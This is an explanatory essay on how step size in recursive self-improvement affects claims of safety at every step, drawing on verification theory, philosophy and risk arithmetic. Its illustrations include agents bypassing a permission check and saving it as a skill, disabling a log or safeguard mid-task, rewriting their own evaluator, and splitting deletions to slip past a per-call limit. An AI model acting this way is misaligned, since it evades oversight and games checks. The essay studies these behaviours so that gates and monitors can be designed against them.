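# What counts as a step in safe recursive self-improvement, and why step size matters for safety claims

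## What does "safe at every step" claim, and what could the step be?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the mechanisms that produce its own later improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Parts of this process are now routine engineering. Anthropic reports that its model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, a figure that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) repeats without treating it as evidence. By the same account, choosing which research problems matter is still the bottleneck. Humans also still audit the results in nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed.

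Anyone who runs a recursive self-improvement process would like to call it safe at every step, but the phrase has no definite meaning until someone says what a step is. If a step is one new model, a developer can spend weeks testing each one. If a step is one machine instruction, a single processor executes billions per second, and hardly any of them could be safe or unsafe by itself.

### States, traces and steps

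A system's state is whatever about it persists from one moment to the next and can affect what it does later. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write the state at time t as

Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ)

where B is the computing substrate, A holds stored artifacts such as memory, skills, tools and workflows, and θ stands for the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. A self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own code, parameters, memory or tools. The system that results is the successor, even if it is the same program with one line altered.

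Gong and colleagues divide a round of improvement into generation, selection and commitment. An updater proposes candidate changes from the current state and recent experience, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the system commits the chosen change, which turns Sₜ into Sₜ₊₁. A gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-modification. Under this scheme, an accepted change need not make the system safer, or even more capable. If the system can revise its own updater or evaluator, anyone tracking the system has to track those parts too.

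A trace is the sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that a system passes through. A state property, such as "the checker is running", is true or false of a single state. A step property, such as "no less safe than before", compares the states before and after a step. An invariant is a state property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. By induction, it then holds in every state of the trace. Reasoning step by step is appealing because one argument about an arbitrary step covers a trace of any length.

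A step is the unit of change to which a safety claim applies. Granularity is how much happens within a step, from little in a fine step to much in a coarse one. The formula does not specify granularity, since going from t to t + 1 could mean writing one note to memory or training for a year. But the choice determines which states are in the trace, because the trace contains only the states where steps begin and end. The induction does not cover the states in between. This gap is harmless if the step is atomic, meaning that nothing else can observe or act on the intermediate states.

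### The candidates, from smallest to largest

| Candidate step | What one step contains | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instruction | One operation of a processor, such as copying a number | A changed memory cell |
| Parameter update | One adjustment of the weights, after a batch of training examples | A slightly different model |
| Code edit | One change to the software around the model | A program that behaves differently when it next runs |
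| Tool call | One request from the model to outside software: run a command, write a file, send a message | Whatever the command did |
| Completed task | Every call and edit between receiving an assignment and handing in the work | The work itself, plus any notes or skills the agent stored |
| Training run | Every parameter update from start to finish, with the data and settings behind them | A new set of weights |
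| Model version | One or more training runs, then testing and release | A successor in use |

The units are ordered by typical size, but they do not nest neatly. A tool call can launch a training run. A code edit can delete one character and disable a permission check, or it can reformat five thousand lines of comments. The choice of unit is therefore a poor guide to how much a step matters, though it does determine how many steps there are. In a made-up example, a developer releases one model a year after ten training runs of 100,000 parameter updates each. That year's work is one step if each release counts as a step, and a million if each parameter update does.

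Many of these events have no lasting effect. Chen and colleagues rank the ways a system can improve during use by how long the improvement lasts. A revised answer vanishes when the episode ends, a temporary update to the weights lasts for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. The harness is everything around a model that turns it into an agent, including its prompts, tool definitions, memory stores and orchestration code. Both people and the agent can read and edit it, which is why Chen and colleagues treat harness changes as the most concrete case of an agent rewriting itself. A tool call is therefore a self-modification if it rewrites the agent's own instructions, but not if it looks up a train timetable, unless the agent keeps the result.

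A definition of recursive self-improvement can also build in a choice of step without anyone noticing. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and develop better AIs, from a "hard" kind, in which a system changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals. The natural step is a model version in the easy kind and a change to an existing system in the hard kind. The post then argues that the hard kind carries no danger of misalignment (here, a new system with the wrong goals), because the AI modifies itself and creates no successor. This doesn't follow, because the definition assumes that the goals survive the change, which is what a safety claim would have to establish. One commenter reasonably asked how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor.

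### Does ordinary learning count?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, modelled self-modification as a rare and distinct event, which would make steps easy to count. In their model, an agent approves the construction of another agent very like itself, with similar goals. In the LessWrong thread on the paper, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, objected that this separated self-modification too sharply from everything else an AI does. He argued that nearly any form of learning changes the learner, and that existing algorithms were already modifying themselves all the time. Another commenter went further and counted any agent that takes in information about the world as self-modifying. On that view, a promise about every self-modification has to cover every parameter update and every remembered fact.

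Commenters who replied tried to define self-modification in terms of source code. One proposed counting an AI as self-modifying only if it can effectively make any change to its code at any time. The commenter contrasted this with a design in which the thinking and decision algorithms stay fixed and only a database of beliefs changes. An AI with that design could never overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of pi, even if that came to seem like a good idea. But the commenter also saw a weakness in this distinction, because the fixed part contains the system's goal, and the goal makes sense only in light of beliefs, which do change.

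Someone else restated the line between self-modification and other change in terms of Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. On this view, a calculator does not modify itself, because its memory changes but its rules do not. The reply was that a universal Turing machine, whose own table never changes, can emulate a machine whose table does. The same run then contains self-modification at one level of description but not at another, and the person who raised this point did not see how to formalise the difference.

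Drawing the line at source code looks worse with present-day systems than it did in 2013. The program that runs a neural network can stay the same from one model to the next, while nearly all the differences between the models are in the weights, which are data. By the source-code test, a training run that transformed a system's behaviour would not count as modifying the system. Steinhardt was therefore right about the boundary, but this does not mean that every change needs the same guarantee.

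In the 2026 literature, researchers mostly grade the changes instead of asking the yes-or-no question. Gong and colleagues use three dimensions: how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the cycle of proposing, selecting and committing changes it carries out without outside intervention. They use these to distinguish three forms of improvement. Local improvement revises behaviour only within an episode. Persistent adaptation carries changes into later interactions. Recursive development alters the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future changes.

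In their example, two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again, and a model later trained on its workflows may inherit the shortcut. The initial failure is identical in both cases, so a monitor that treats each response as a step would record the same violation for both agents and miss that only the second kept the shortcut for later use.

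Chen and colleagues instead base their main distinction on the standard by which the system judges its changes. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, while open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement. This distinction probably matters more for a claim of safety at every step, because in open-ended self-improvement a step can alter the test that later steps have to pass. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell which kind of improvement a real system is doing. Gong and colleagues discuss a coding agent that revises its own orchestration code, with better reported results, and they note that whether this amounts to recursive development depends on how the revisions affect later updates.

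### Acting, checking and claiming

Even after someone has chosen a unit, "step" tends to cover three things: the unit in which the system acts, the unit in which a person or program checks it, and the unit the safety claim covers. Suppose a coding agent makes two hundred tool calls in an afternoon. The developer's tests run once, when the agent hands in the finished change, and the developer's public statement is about the model version that comes out at the end of the quarter. Each unit is sensible for its purpose, but a safety assurance is of little use if the developer switches between them without saying so.

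When the check is coarser than the action, tests run only on the finished change, so they miss a safeguard that the agent switched off at call 90 and restored at call 140. When the claim is finer than the check, the developer is vouching for events that nobody examined. When the claim is coarser than the check, the developer must also show how the checked steps combine. Approving two hundred separate edits doesn't establish that the resulting model version is safe, because the edits may add up to drift, a large total change made of steps that each look acceptable.

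The survey by Chen and colleagues classifies systems by who validates an improvement, and the categories also differ in the unit of checking. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews each change. With a human "on the loop", an automatic signal such as a test suite, a reward model or a proof checker is used to check the changes, while people audit outcomes and decide on deployment. A closed loop has no human review. Most of the surveyed work is "on the loop", so the automatic checks cover small steps and the human checks cover larger ones. A developer in that position who says that humans check the system's changes is right only about deployments, since the individual edits are checked automatically.

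Gong and colleagues propose four units for evaluation, and a safety claim could use any of them. A state is a configuration of the system, and an accepted update is the change from one state to the next. Trajectories show effects that build up or arrive late, and lineages show what derived artifacts and successor systems inherit. The saved shortcut shows why they want the longer units. An evaluator that scores only task completion would pass the update that stored the shortcut, and deleting the skill later would not remove it from a model already trained on its use.

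### One action under several descriptions

The question of what counts as a step rests on an older problem, how to count actions, which philosophers debated in the 1960s and 1970s. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson imagined a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson held that the man does one thing, which has four descriptions. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counted several acts. He argued that the man lights the room by flipping the switch but does not flip the switch by lighting the room, and since nothing can stand in a one-way relation to itself, the flipping and the lighting must be two acts. A defender of Davidson can answer that "by" relates two descriptions of a single act.

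The same question arises for an agent that writes one line to a settings file, thereby turns off a log, and thereby leaves its overseer unable to see what it does next. Davidson would count one action here and Goldman three. A failure rate per action means nothing until someone stipulates what counts as one action, though engineers can do that without settling whether Davidson or Goldman was right.

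How a change is described affects whether it passes the gate, as well as how many steps it counts as. Suppose an agent turns off its log by writing one line to a permitted file. A gate that examines this as a file write would allow it under a rule about which files the agent may write to, but a gate that examines it as turning off the log would reject it under a rule against disabling oversight.

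It can also be unclear when a step ends. Judith Jarvis Thomson's "The Time of a Killing" (1971) asks when a killing took place if the victim was shot but died only later. Similar cases are common in software. On Monday, an agent may change a settings file that no program reads until a restart on Thursday. If the step ends when the agent saves the file, a test on Tuesday will show no problem because the change hasn't taken effect yet.

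### The general form of a claim

With those choices made, a claim of safety at every step has this form: for every step of kind U, property P holds with probability at least 1 − δ, under assumptions A. In symbols, for every k,

Pr[ P(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) | A ] ≥ 1 − δ

where sₖ and sₖ₊₁ are the states before and after step k, and δ (delta) is the largest chance of failure that the claim allows in one step. If P is a state property, it depends on sₖ₊₁ alone. A developer might assert, for example, that after every merged code edit the permission checks still work, with probability at least 0.999, provided that the test machines behave like the ones in service. Replace "merged code edit" with "tool call" and the sentence reads almost the same, but the tests that supported it no longer do.

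The probability 1 − δ applies to each step separately, so it is a weaker guarantee than a probability of 1 − δ that no step ever fails. The difference between the two grows with the number of steps. Anyone who states the probability should also say whether it comes from randomness in training, variation in the tasks or the tester's own uncertainty.

The safety claim can depend mostly on its assumptions, A. In their work on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff valued proofs because, if the axioms are true, a proof adds no significant independent risk of failure at each self-modification. For a deployed system, A would normally also have to include the more mundane assumption that nobody else changes the system between steps.

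For example, an agent might have a planner that writes plans and a checker that reads each plan and blocks any that breaks a rule, such as a rule against deleting files outside a working folder. Only plans that pass the checker run. The agent now has to adopt a new plan format, so the planner must start writing it and the checker must start reading it. Each state is a pair, with the planner's format first and the checker's second. The trace starts at (old, old) and should finish at (new, new), and the property to preserve is that no plan runs unless the checker has read it correctly. The planner and checker are in separate files, so the change takes at least two steps if the unit U is an edit to one file, but only one if U is a completed task.

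## Can the same change be safe in large steps and unsafe in small ones?

It can, and the upgrade of the planner and checker is an example. If a step is one completed task, the upgrade goes from (old, old) to (new, new), and the checker can read every plan in both states. If a step is a single file write, the upgrade also passes through a state in which the planner and checker use different formats. What happens in that state depends on what the checker does with a plan it cannot read.

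### The upgrade, one write at a time

Suppose the agent rewrites the planner first, which puts the system at (new, old). Plans now arrive in the new format, but the checker can read only the old one. If its designers built it to pass whatever it cannot read, a plan to delete files outside the working folder will run unchecked. The agent then rewrites the checker, which puts the system at (new, new), and the checker can read the plans again. Tests run before the first rewrite and after the second would both pass.

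Rewriting the checker first also lets plans run unchecked, because at (old, new) the planner still writes old-format plans and the checker can read only new-format ones.

| State (planner, checker) | If the checker passes what it cannot read | If the checker blocks what it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| (old, old) | Only approved plans run | Only approved plans run |
| (new, old) | Every plan runs, unchecked | No plan runs |
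| (old, new) | Every plan runs, unchecked | No plan runs |
| (new, new) | Only approved plans run | Only approved plans run |

A checker that blocks plans it cannot read avoids the danger whichever edit comes first, but no plan can run until the second edit is made. In *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, Leslie Lamport (1993) gives the usual names for the two concerns: a safety property asserts that something bad does not happen, and a liveness property asserts that something good does happen. Blocking keeps the upgrade safe but sacrifices liveness, possibly permanently. If the agent makes its edits by running plans, the checker also blocks the second edit because it cannot read that plan, and the agent stays half upgraded until a person intervenes. A checker that passes unreadable plans would let the second edit through, but if the planner had changed first, the edit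 that installs the new checker would go unchecked.

Blocking also works only if the checker can tell when it cannot read a plan. Suppose file paths start from the working folder in the old format and from the top of the disk in the new one. The old checker takes an instruction to delete "archive/notes" to mean a file inside the working folder, and approves it. The program that runs the plans follows the new format and deletes a different file.

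There is a safe route, but it takes more steps. The agent first teaches the checker to read both formats, then changes the planner, and finally removes the old format from the checker:

(old, old) → (old, both) → (new, both) → (new, new)

In all four states the checker can read what the planner writes, as long as each plan is labeled with its format. Engineers change database layouts and network protocols in much the same way when they must keep the system running. So small steps are not hazardous in themselves. The two-write upgrade is unsafe because of one state it passes through, and a claim about completed tasks does not cover that state.

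### What grouping preserves

Grouping steps means keeping only some of the states in a trace, including the first and last, and splitting a step means putting intermediate states back in. Three rules determine which claims still hold after either change. The derivations are elementary and have no particular source, except that the rule about "the next step" is Lamport's.

If a state property holds after every small step, it also holds after every large step made of them, because each large step ends where its last small step ends. But a property can hold after every large step and fail after a small step within one, as with (new, old). Promising that a property holds after every file write is therefore stronger than promising that it holds after every task.

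Researchers in program verification faced this difference when they turned to programs with several processes running at the same time. In the method that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the 1960s, one proves that if P is true before a piece of code runs, then Q is true when it finishes. This doesn't specify what is true while the code is running, which does no harm if the code runs alone. Lamport explains that once other processes can act in the meantime, one has to ask what remains true throughout the execution. He answers this by proving an invariant by induction, with one atomic operation as the step, which requires first deciding which operations are atomic.

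Reasoning about intermediate states also takes more work. For a program with one process, the number of conditions to prove is proportional to the number of statements. In Susan Owicki and David Gries's method for several processes, it grows with the square of the number of statements, because each statement might invalidate an assumption that the proof makes about another process. Lamport wrote in 1993 that he knew of no case in which anyone had used their method to verify code that people actually compiled and ran.

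If a property of steps is transitive, it still holds when steps are grouped into one larger step. Transitive means that whenever the property holds from s to t and from t to u, it also holds from s to u. "No less safe than before" is transitive if safety is a number on one fixed scale, because a series of edits can't lower the number if no single edit does.

Real gates usually need some tolerance, since no test gives exactly the same score twice, and a tolerance destroys transitivity. Let d(s, t) be the difference between two states on whatever scale the gate uses, and suppose that every accepted step satisfies d(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) ≤ ε. The most that follows for the whole trace is

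d(s₀, sₙ) ≤ d(s₀, s₁) + d(s₁, s₂) + … + d(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ≤ nε

Suppose the checker catches 99% of forbidden plans, and the gate accepts any edit that lowers this rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the worst case, the checker will catch only 79% after 200 accepted edits, although no edit broke the rule. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the rate by 0.1 points, the typical change after 200 edits would be about √200 × 0.1, or 1.4 points. But an agent that selects edits for speed will tend to favour edits that make the checker do less checking, so the changes will mostly lower the rate.

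Transitivity also fails if the standard of comparison changes between steps, even when the tolerance is zero. This can happen in open-ended self-improvement, where a system can revise its own evaluator. Suppose the first evaluator counts how many forbidden deletions the checker blocks. The system replaces it with one that measures how fast the checker works. This edit passes because it leaves the number of blocked deletions unchanged. The next edit removes half of the checker's rules and also passes, because the checker is now faster. Each state is no worse than the one before by the standard in force at the time, yet the last state is worse than the first by the developer's original standard.

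A developer can avoid both problems by comparing every state with the starting state on the original scale and requiring d(s₀, sₖ) ≤ D. Since s₀ is fixed, this is a state property, and grouping steps preserves it. The drawback is that even legitimate improvements will eventually reach the limit, and someone then has to approve a new reference point. After m approvals the total change can be as large as mD, so the same drift can build up across approvals. However, a developer who approves three reference points a year can examine each one much more closely than each of two hundred edits.

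Even if a step property is transitive, it can hold across a large step and fail for a smaller step inside it. For example, an upgrade from (old, old) to (new, new) can leave the system no less safe than it was at the start, even though the first write made it less safe. A limit on the total change has the same weakness, because a system can go far beyond the limit and come back before the step ends. Splitting a step therefore always requires checking the states in between.

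### Drift and the self-torturer

Philosophers have studied drift as a problem about rational choice. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes a familiar situation in which repeating an act does significant harm over time, although the harm from each act is insubstantial. His main example comes from Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990).

The blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Philosophy, Etc., 2011) describes a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings numbered from 0 to 1,000. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, but he can distinguish settings that are far apart, and the high ones are excruciating. Each week he may try all the settings, and must then either stay at his current one or move up by one. He gets $10,000 each time he moves up, and he can never move back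 down.

At every choice, moving up seems better to the self-torturer, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always moves up, he ends up with $10 million and in agony, and he would gladly return the money to get back to 0. His preferences are not transitive, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn thought most people are in a similar position. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes one of his parallels, in which one more bite of food gives pleasure and won't make us look fatter, but very many bites will.

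A common reply is that the small steps are harmful after all. "Self Torture and Group Beneficence" (1997), by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, gives a version of this reply. If the man would give up more than $10 million to escape from setting 1,000, then the thousand steps together do him more than $10 million worth of harm. That averages more than $10,000 a step, so at least one step wasn't worth taking. This calculation assumes that the harms of the steps add up on a single scale. A defender of the puzzle can reject that assumption by arguing that pain consists in how it feels, so a step the man can't feel adds no pain.

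But the man can also detect the difference between neighbouring settings by comparing each one with 0 instead of with the setting before it. At some point he will reach the first setting that he can tell apart from 0. That setting feels the same as the one below it when he compares them directly, but only the lower one feels the same as 0. If his answers near the boundary vary between trials, the share of trials in which he notices a difference will rise with the setting, and he can detect that too. I find this reply convincing about measurement, though it does not settle where he should stop.

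Quinn's own answer was that the man should pick an acceptable setting in advance and stop there, even though one more step will look better when he reaches it. This raises the question of when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. White considers three approaches to the puzzle, and the first is about this question.

Each answer suggests a design for a gate. If the problem is measurement, the gate should compare each new state with the original one, because small differences may have added up since then. If the problem is resolve, the developer should fix a total allowance before the first step and not reopen it later. Either way, comparing each state only with its predecessor is not enough. In one respect the developer is worse off than the self-torturer, who can try every setting before he moves, because nobody can try out all the future versions of a system that rewrites itself.

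A limit on an agent's side effects has the same problem if it applies to each step separately. Suppose an agent may delete at most five files per tool call. The gate would refuse a single command to delete 1,000 files but accept 200 commands that delete five each. Because the agent decides how to divide its work into calls, it could get around the limit without intending to, by trying again in smaller batches after a refusal.

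A penalty for side effects needs a baseline to compare the agent's effects with. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues considered several in "Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" (2019). Using the world's starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Using a world in which the agent never acted avoids this, but can give the agent an incentive to undo its own good work. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so once the agent has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

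Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, since the vase is already off the belt and doing nothing leaves it intact. But each step is then measured from whatever state the agent's earlier actions produced. If the agent is penalized at every step, the penalties still add up in its total reward. If a developer instead uses the measure as a pass/fail test, with a limit of ε per step, no total is kept, and n steps that each pass can have a combined effect of nε. Limiting the running total over the whole task would prevent this, as long as the agent cannot reset the total by starting a new task.

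### When "the next step" changes meaning

Some claims can become false when a step is split into smaller ones, even if the system does the same things in the same order. One example is the rule "the step after any change to the checker is a test of the checker". An agent that upgrades the checker in one task and tests it in the next obeys this rule if steps are completed tasks. If steps are file writes, the same agent breaks the rule if it writes a log entry between the upgrade and the test.

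Lamport's *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983) dealt with this problem and introduced invariance under stuttering. Lamport later recalled that the puzzle at the time was how to prove that a fine-grained program correctly implements a coarse-grained one. A programmer may think of x := x + 1, which adds one to x, as a single operation, but the processor does it in three, loading x, adding one and storing the result. Proving that the three instructions implement the one statement requires a specification that both versions can satisfy.

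The clock example in *Stuttering Steps* (Lamport, 2018) shows why a specification should allow steps that change nothing it describes. A clock that displays hours and minutes passes through the states 11:23, 11:24, 11:25. A clock that also displays seconds should count as a correct hour-and-minute clock, because anyone can ignore the seconds. But ignoring them gives a trace such as 11:23, 11:23, 11:23, 11:24, which violates a specification that requires the minute to change at every step. Lamport points out that this would be odd, because the specification of one clock would imply that the universe contains no clock that displays seconds.

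A stuttering step is one that leaves everything the specification mentions unchanged. A specification is invariant under stuttering if adding or removing a finite number of such repetitions never affects whether a trace satisfies it. To get this for the clock, one requires that at each step the minute either advances by one or stays the same. Lamport writes the general form as

[N]ᵥ = N ∨ (v′ = v)

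where N is the change that the specification describes, v stands for the variables it mentions, v′ for their values after the step, and ∨ means "or". On its own, this formula also allows a clock that stops for ever, so a specification needs a separate liveness requirement to make the clock keep going.

The rule about testing the checker needs a similar fix. "A test eventually follows every change to the checker" no longer depends on the size of a step, but it lets the agent run any number of plans before the test. "No plan runs between a change to the checker and a passing test" is better because it refers to the order of events rather than counting steps, so extra log entries don't affect it.

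Stuttering also gives a way to recognise a harmless split. When the processor carries out x := x + 1 as three instructions, and nothing else touches x, x takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1. In every intermediate state, x has its value from either before or after the change. The two-write upgrade fails this test because (new, old) matches neither (old, old) nor (new, new), so the two writes do not implement a single-step upgrade. Lamport compares a trace to a video, which is a valid record of a system only if every state the system reaches appears in at least one frame. Repeated frames do no harm, but a video showing only the beginning and end of the upgrade is not a valid record, because it leaves out (new, old).

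### Making several writes count as one

A developer may leave out the intermediate state (new, old) if nothing can act on or observe the system while it is in that state. Somebody has to enforce this, because calling the upgrade one task does not stop the program that runs plans from starting a plan between the two writes.

Even adding one to a counter can go wrong. Suppose two agents share a count of blocked plans, and an alarm goes off when the count reaches six. The count is four when the checker blocks one plan from each agent at almost the same moment. Two processes each load four, add one, and store five. The checker has now blocked six plans, but the alarm doesn't go off because the count is only five.

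The simplest way for the agent to change the planner and checker together is to write the new versions into a separate folder that nothing uses yet, then switch a single pointer from the old folder to the new one. The preparation is stuttering because it leaves the working system unchanged, and the pair changes in one write. This works only if the program that runs plans follows the pointer just once for each plan. If it looks up the planner before the switch and the checker after it, it will combine an old planner with a new checker, which is the state the switch was meant to avoid.

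The other usual solution is a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. The upgrade holds the lock while it rewrites both files, and the program that runs plans must hold the same lock while it runs one. Richard Lipton's "Reduction: A Method of Proving Properties of Parallel Programs" (1975) explains why this is enough. Someone reasoning about a program may treat a series of operations as one if any operations of other processes that fall in between can be moved before or after the series without changing the result.

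An operation is a right mover if it can always swap places with the next operation of another process without changing the outcome. A left mover can swap in the same way with the operation before it. Taking a lock is a right mover because whatever another process does immediately afterwards cannot involve that lock, so it could have come first. Releasing a lock is a left mover for a similar reason. Reading or writing a file that the lock protects can move either way. A series of operations can count as a single step if it consists of right movers, then at most one operation that cannot move, then left movers. The series must also be able to finish once it has begun.

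Suppose another process writes to a log while the upgrade is half done. The trace is: take lock, write planner, write log, write checker, release lock. The log entry doesn't involve the planner or checker, so it can move to the end without affecting anything, which puts the upgrade's four operations next to each other. But if there is no lock and the other process runs a plan instead of writing to the log, that operation can't move. The old checker would have checked an old-format plan before the upgrade, and the new checker would have checked a new-format plan after it. The plan runs unchecked only between the planner and checker writes, so no rearranged trace has the same result.

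Lamport (2008), in *The Specification Language TLA+*, states a well-known special case of reduction. If processes use their shared variables only inside mutually exclusive sections of code, we can treat each section as a single atomic step. Lamport and Ernie Cohen published a single theorem in 1998 that covers this case and the other earlier results of its kind.

The conditions are easy to break. A lock only stops programs that check it, and an agent that can edit the program that runs plans can delete the check. If the machine crashes after the first write, the lock may disappear while the mismatched files stay on the disk. Database systems keep a record that lets them finish or undo an interrupted change, but nobody can undo an email that the agent sent during the change. A claim that treats the upgrade as atomic should therefore list as assumptions the lock, the recovery procedure and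 the agent's inability to alter either.

### Upgrading a program that is already running

An atomic switch can still fail if a plan in the old format is waiting for the checker when the pointer changes. The new checker cannot read that plan, even though the system never passed through (new, old) or (old, new). Describing the state as a pair of formats left out the queue of waiting plans.

Engineers have met this problem for decades in telephone networks, banks and other services that cannot shut down for every upgrade. In *The evolving philosophers problem*, Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee (1990) looked for general rules for changing the structure of a running system without knowing what each component is computing. Their condition is called quiescence: a component is not in the middle of an exchange with any other component, and no new exchange that needs it will begin. The checker is quiescent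 once it has dealt with every waiting plan and the planner has stopped sending more. Replacing it then avoids the problem of leftover plans, but the rest of the system has to wait. The wait may be milliseconds for a web server and hours for an agent in the middle of a long task.

Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, asked at which points in its execution a program can be validly updated. They defined an update as valid if the program, after the update, eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by running from the start. They proved that no algorithm can decide this correctly in every case. In outline, the program may be about to run some arbitrary code, and may reach a state of the new version only if that code finishes. A general test for validity would therefore also determine whether any given code finishes,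 which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can do. Particular updates can still be proved valid, and Gupta and colleagues gave sufficient conditions for validity.

Their definition of validity also has a weakness, which *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) showed with the file server vsftpd. One of its new versions limited the number of connections from a single computer. Suppose a computer already has more connections than the new limit when the update arrives, and keeps them open. The server then never reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. The update therefore counts as invalid, even though users would want to keep those connections, whereas an update that cut off every user would count as valid.

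Hayden and colleagues concluded that no general definition would work, and that programmers should state what they expect a client of the program to see. For example, a database programmer might state that a value stored before the update is still there afterwards. To check such a statement, they combine the old program, the new program and the code that converts the old program's data. The merged program has a flag that records whether the update has happened, and at every point where an update could occur, it arbitrarily either updates or continues. An ordinary verification tool then explores both possibilities. They proved that the merged program is free of errors if and only if the original program is free of errors no matter which of the programmer's allowed update points is used.

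They tried this on six successive updates to Redis, a widely used database of about 12,000 lines of code, and on some small programs of their own. One tool, Otter, ran the merged programs on symbols that stand for many possible inputs. It handled every program, often in less than a minute, and found all the mistakes they had planted in the Redis updates. The other tool, Thor, can give full proofs but could not handle a program as large as Redis. It did find a mistake they had accidentally made in one of the small programs. Checking a merged program took about four times as long, on average, as checking a single version, mainly because each possible moment for the update added another set of paths to explore.

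The Redis results fall short of a proof. To keep the work manageable, Hayden and colleagues limited "anything a client might do in between" to one operation. Their method covered only single-threaded programs, and they left out the server's main loop and network code. Still, they checked whether an update that works at one moment also works at another, which is what matters for step size.

The safety of updating a running program depends heavily on where the programmer allows updates. Hayden, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety Using Efficient Systematic Testing*, applied updates to three server programs at every distinct point reached during the programs' own tests. They compared three rules for timing. The first forbids updates to any function that is currently running. The second permits such updates only when they provably cannot cause a data type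 mismatch. Under the third, programmers pick the places by hand, in the loops where the server waits for its next request. All three rules prevented most failures, but only the hand-picked places prevented all of them, and picking them also took the least effort.

For an agent that repeatedly writes a plan, has it checked and runs it, the equivalent point is the end of each round, when no plan is waiting or running. The agent can't install its own upgrade at that point by running a plan, because that plan would still be in progress. The plan can prepare the new planner and checker, but something outside it has to make the switch after it finishes.

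## How does a risk per step add up over many steps?

The general form of a safety claim lets each step fail with probability up to δ. Suppose every step fails with probability exactly δ, no step's outcome affects another's, and a failure is permanent, as when an edit corrupts the system's goals and nobody notices. The chance of getting through n steps without a failure is then (1 − δ)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

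1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−nδ)

When the risk per step, δ, is small, the total risk over n steps depends almost entirely on nδ. A system that makes a million edits, each with a one-in-a-million risk, has a 63% chance of at least one failure. A 1% risk per model generation adds up to 18% over 20 generations.

The formula also converts a risk from one unit to another. If a generation consists of 1,000 independent edits, a risk of about one in 100,000 per edit equals 1% per generation. A developer who quotes the smaller figure without its unit makes the system sound a thousand times safer than it is.

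The total risk can be higher when failures are related than when they are independent. Suppose exactly one of a million edits will fail, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each edit then has a one-in-a-million risk, but a failure is certain. If the only information is that each of n steps has a risk of at most δ, the strongest guarantee is that the total risk is at most nδ. Guaranteeing a total risk of at most 1% over a million edits, without assuming anything about how failures are related, therefore requires each edit's risk to be at most one in 100 million.

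### Failures that share a cause

The steps of a single process are rarely independent, because they all rely on the same checker, tests and assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the checker has a fault that would ruin every edit. The chance of failure is then 1% whether the process makes one edit or a million.

In a less extreme case, a faulty checker wrongly passes one edit in a thousand and a sound checker wrongly passes none. If the checker has a 1% chance of being faulty, the risk for any one edit is 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, as in the independent example.

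| Number of edits | Chance of failure if edits fail independently | Chance of failure if only a faulty checker can cause one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 1.0% |

So the risk per edit does not determine the total, and a developer who has measured a 1% risk per generation can't divide by 1,000 to get the risk per edit. The remedies also differ. A second copy of a faulty checker would have the same fault. A long run of edits without a failure is good evidence that the checker is sound, but it doesn't lower an independent risk on the next edit.

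Most systems will have both shared and independent risks. With a 1% chance of a shared fault that ruins everything and an independent risk of one in a million per edit, the total risk is 1.1% after 1,000 edits and 64% after a million. Most of the risk comes from the shared fault at first and from independent failures in the long run.

### A billion self-modifications

The 2013 work on tiling agents relied on proofs to remove the independent part of the risk, leaving only shared causes such as a false axiom. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky added that statistical testing was unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as edits to the code representing the system's goals. He limited the case for proofs to early stages, when the modifications happen inside a computer chip, which is highly deterministic.

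In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky put the number of successive self-modifications at a billion. If failures are independent, keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of one in 100 billion per step.

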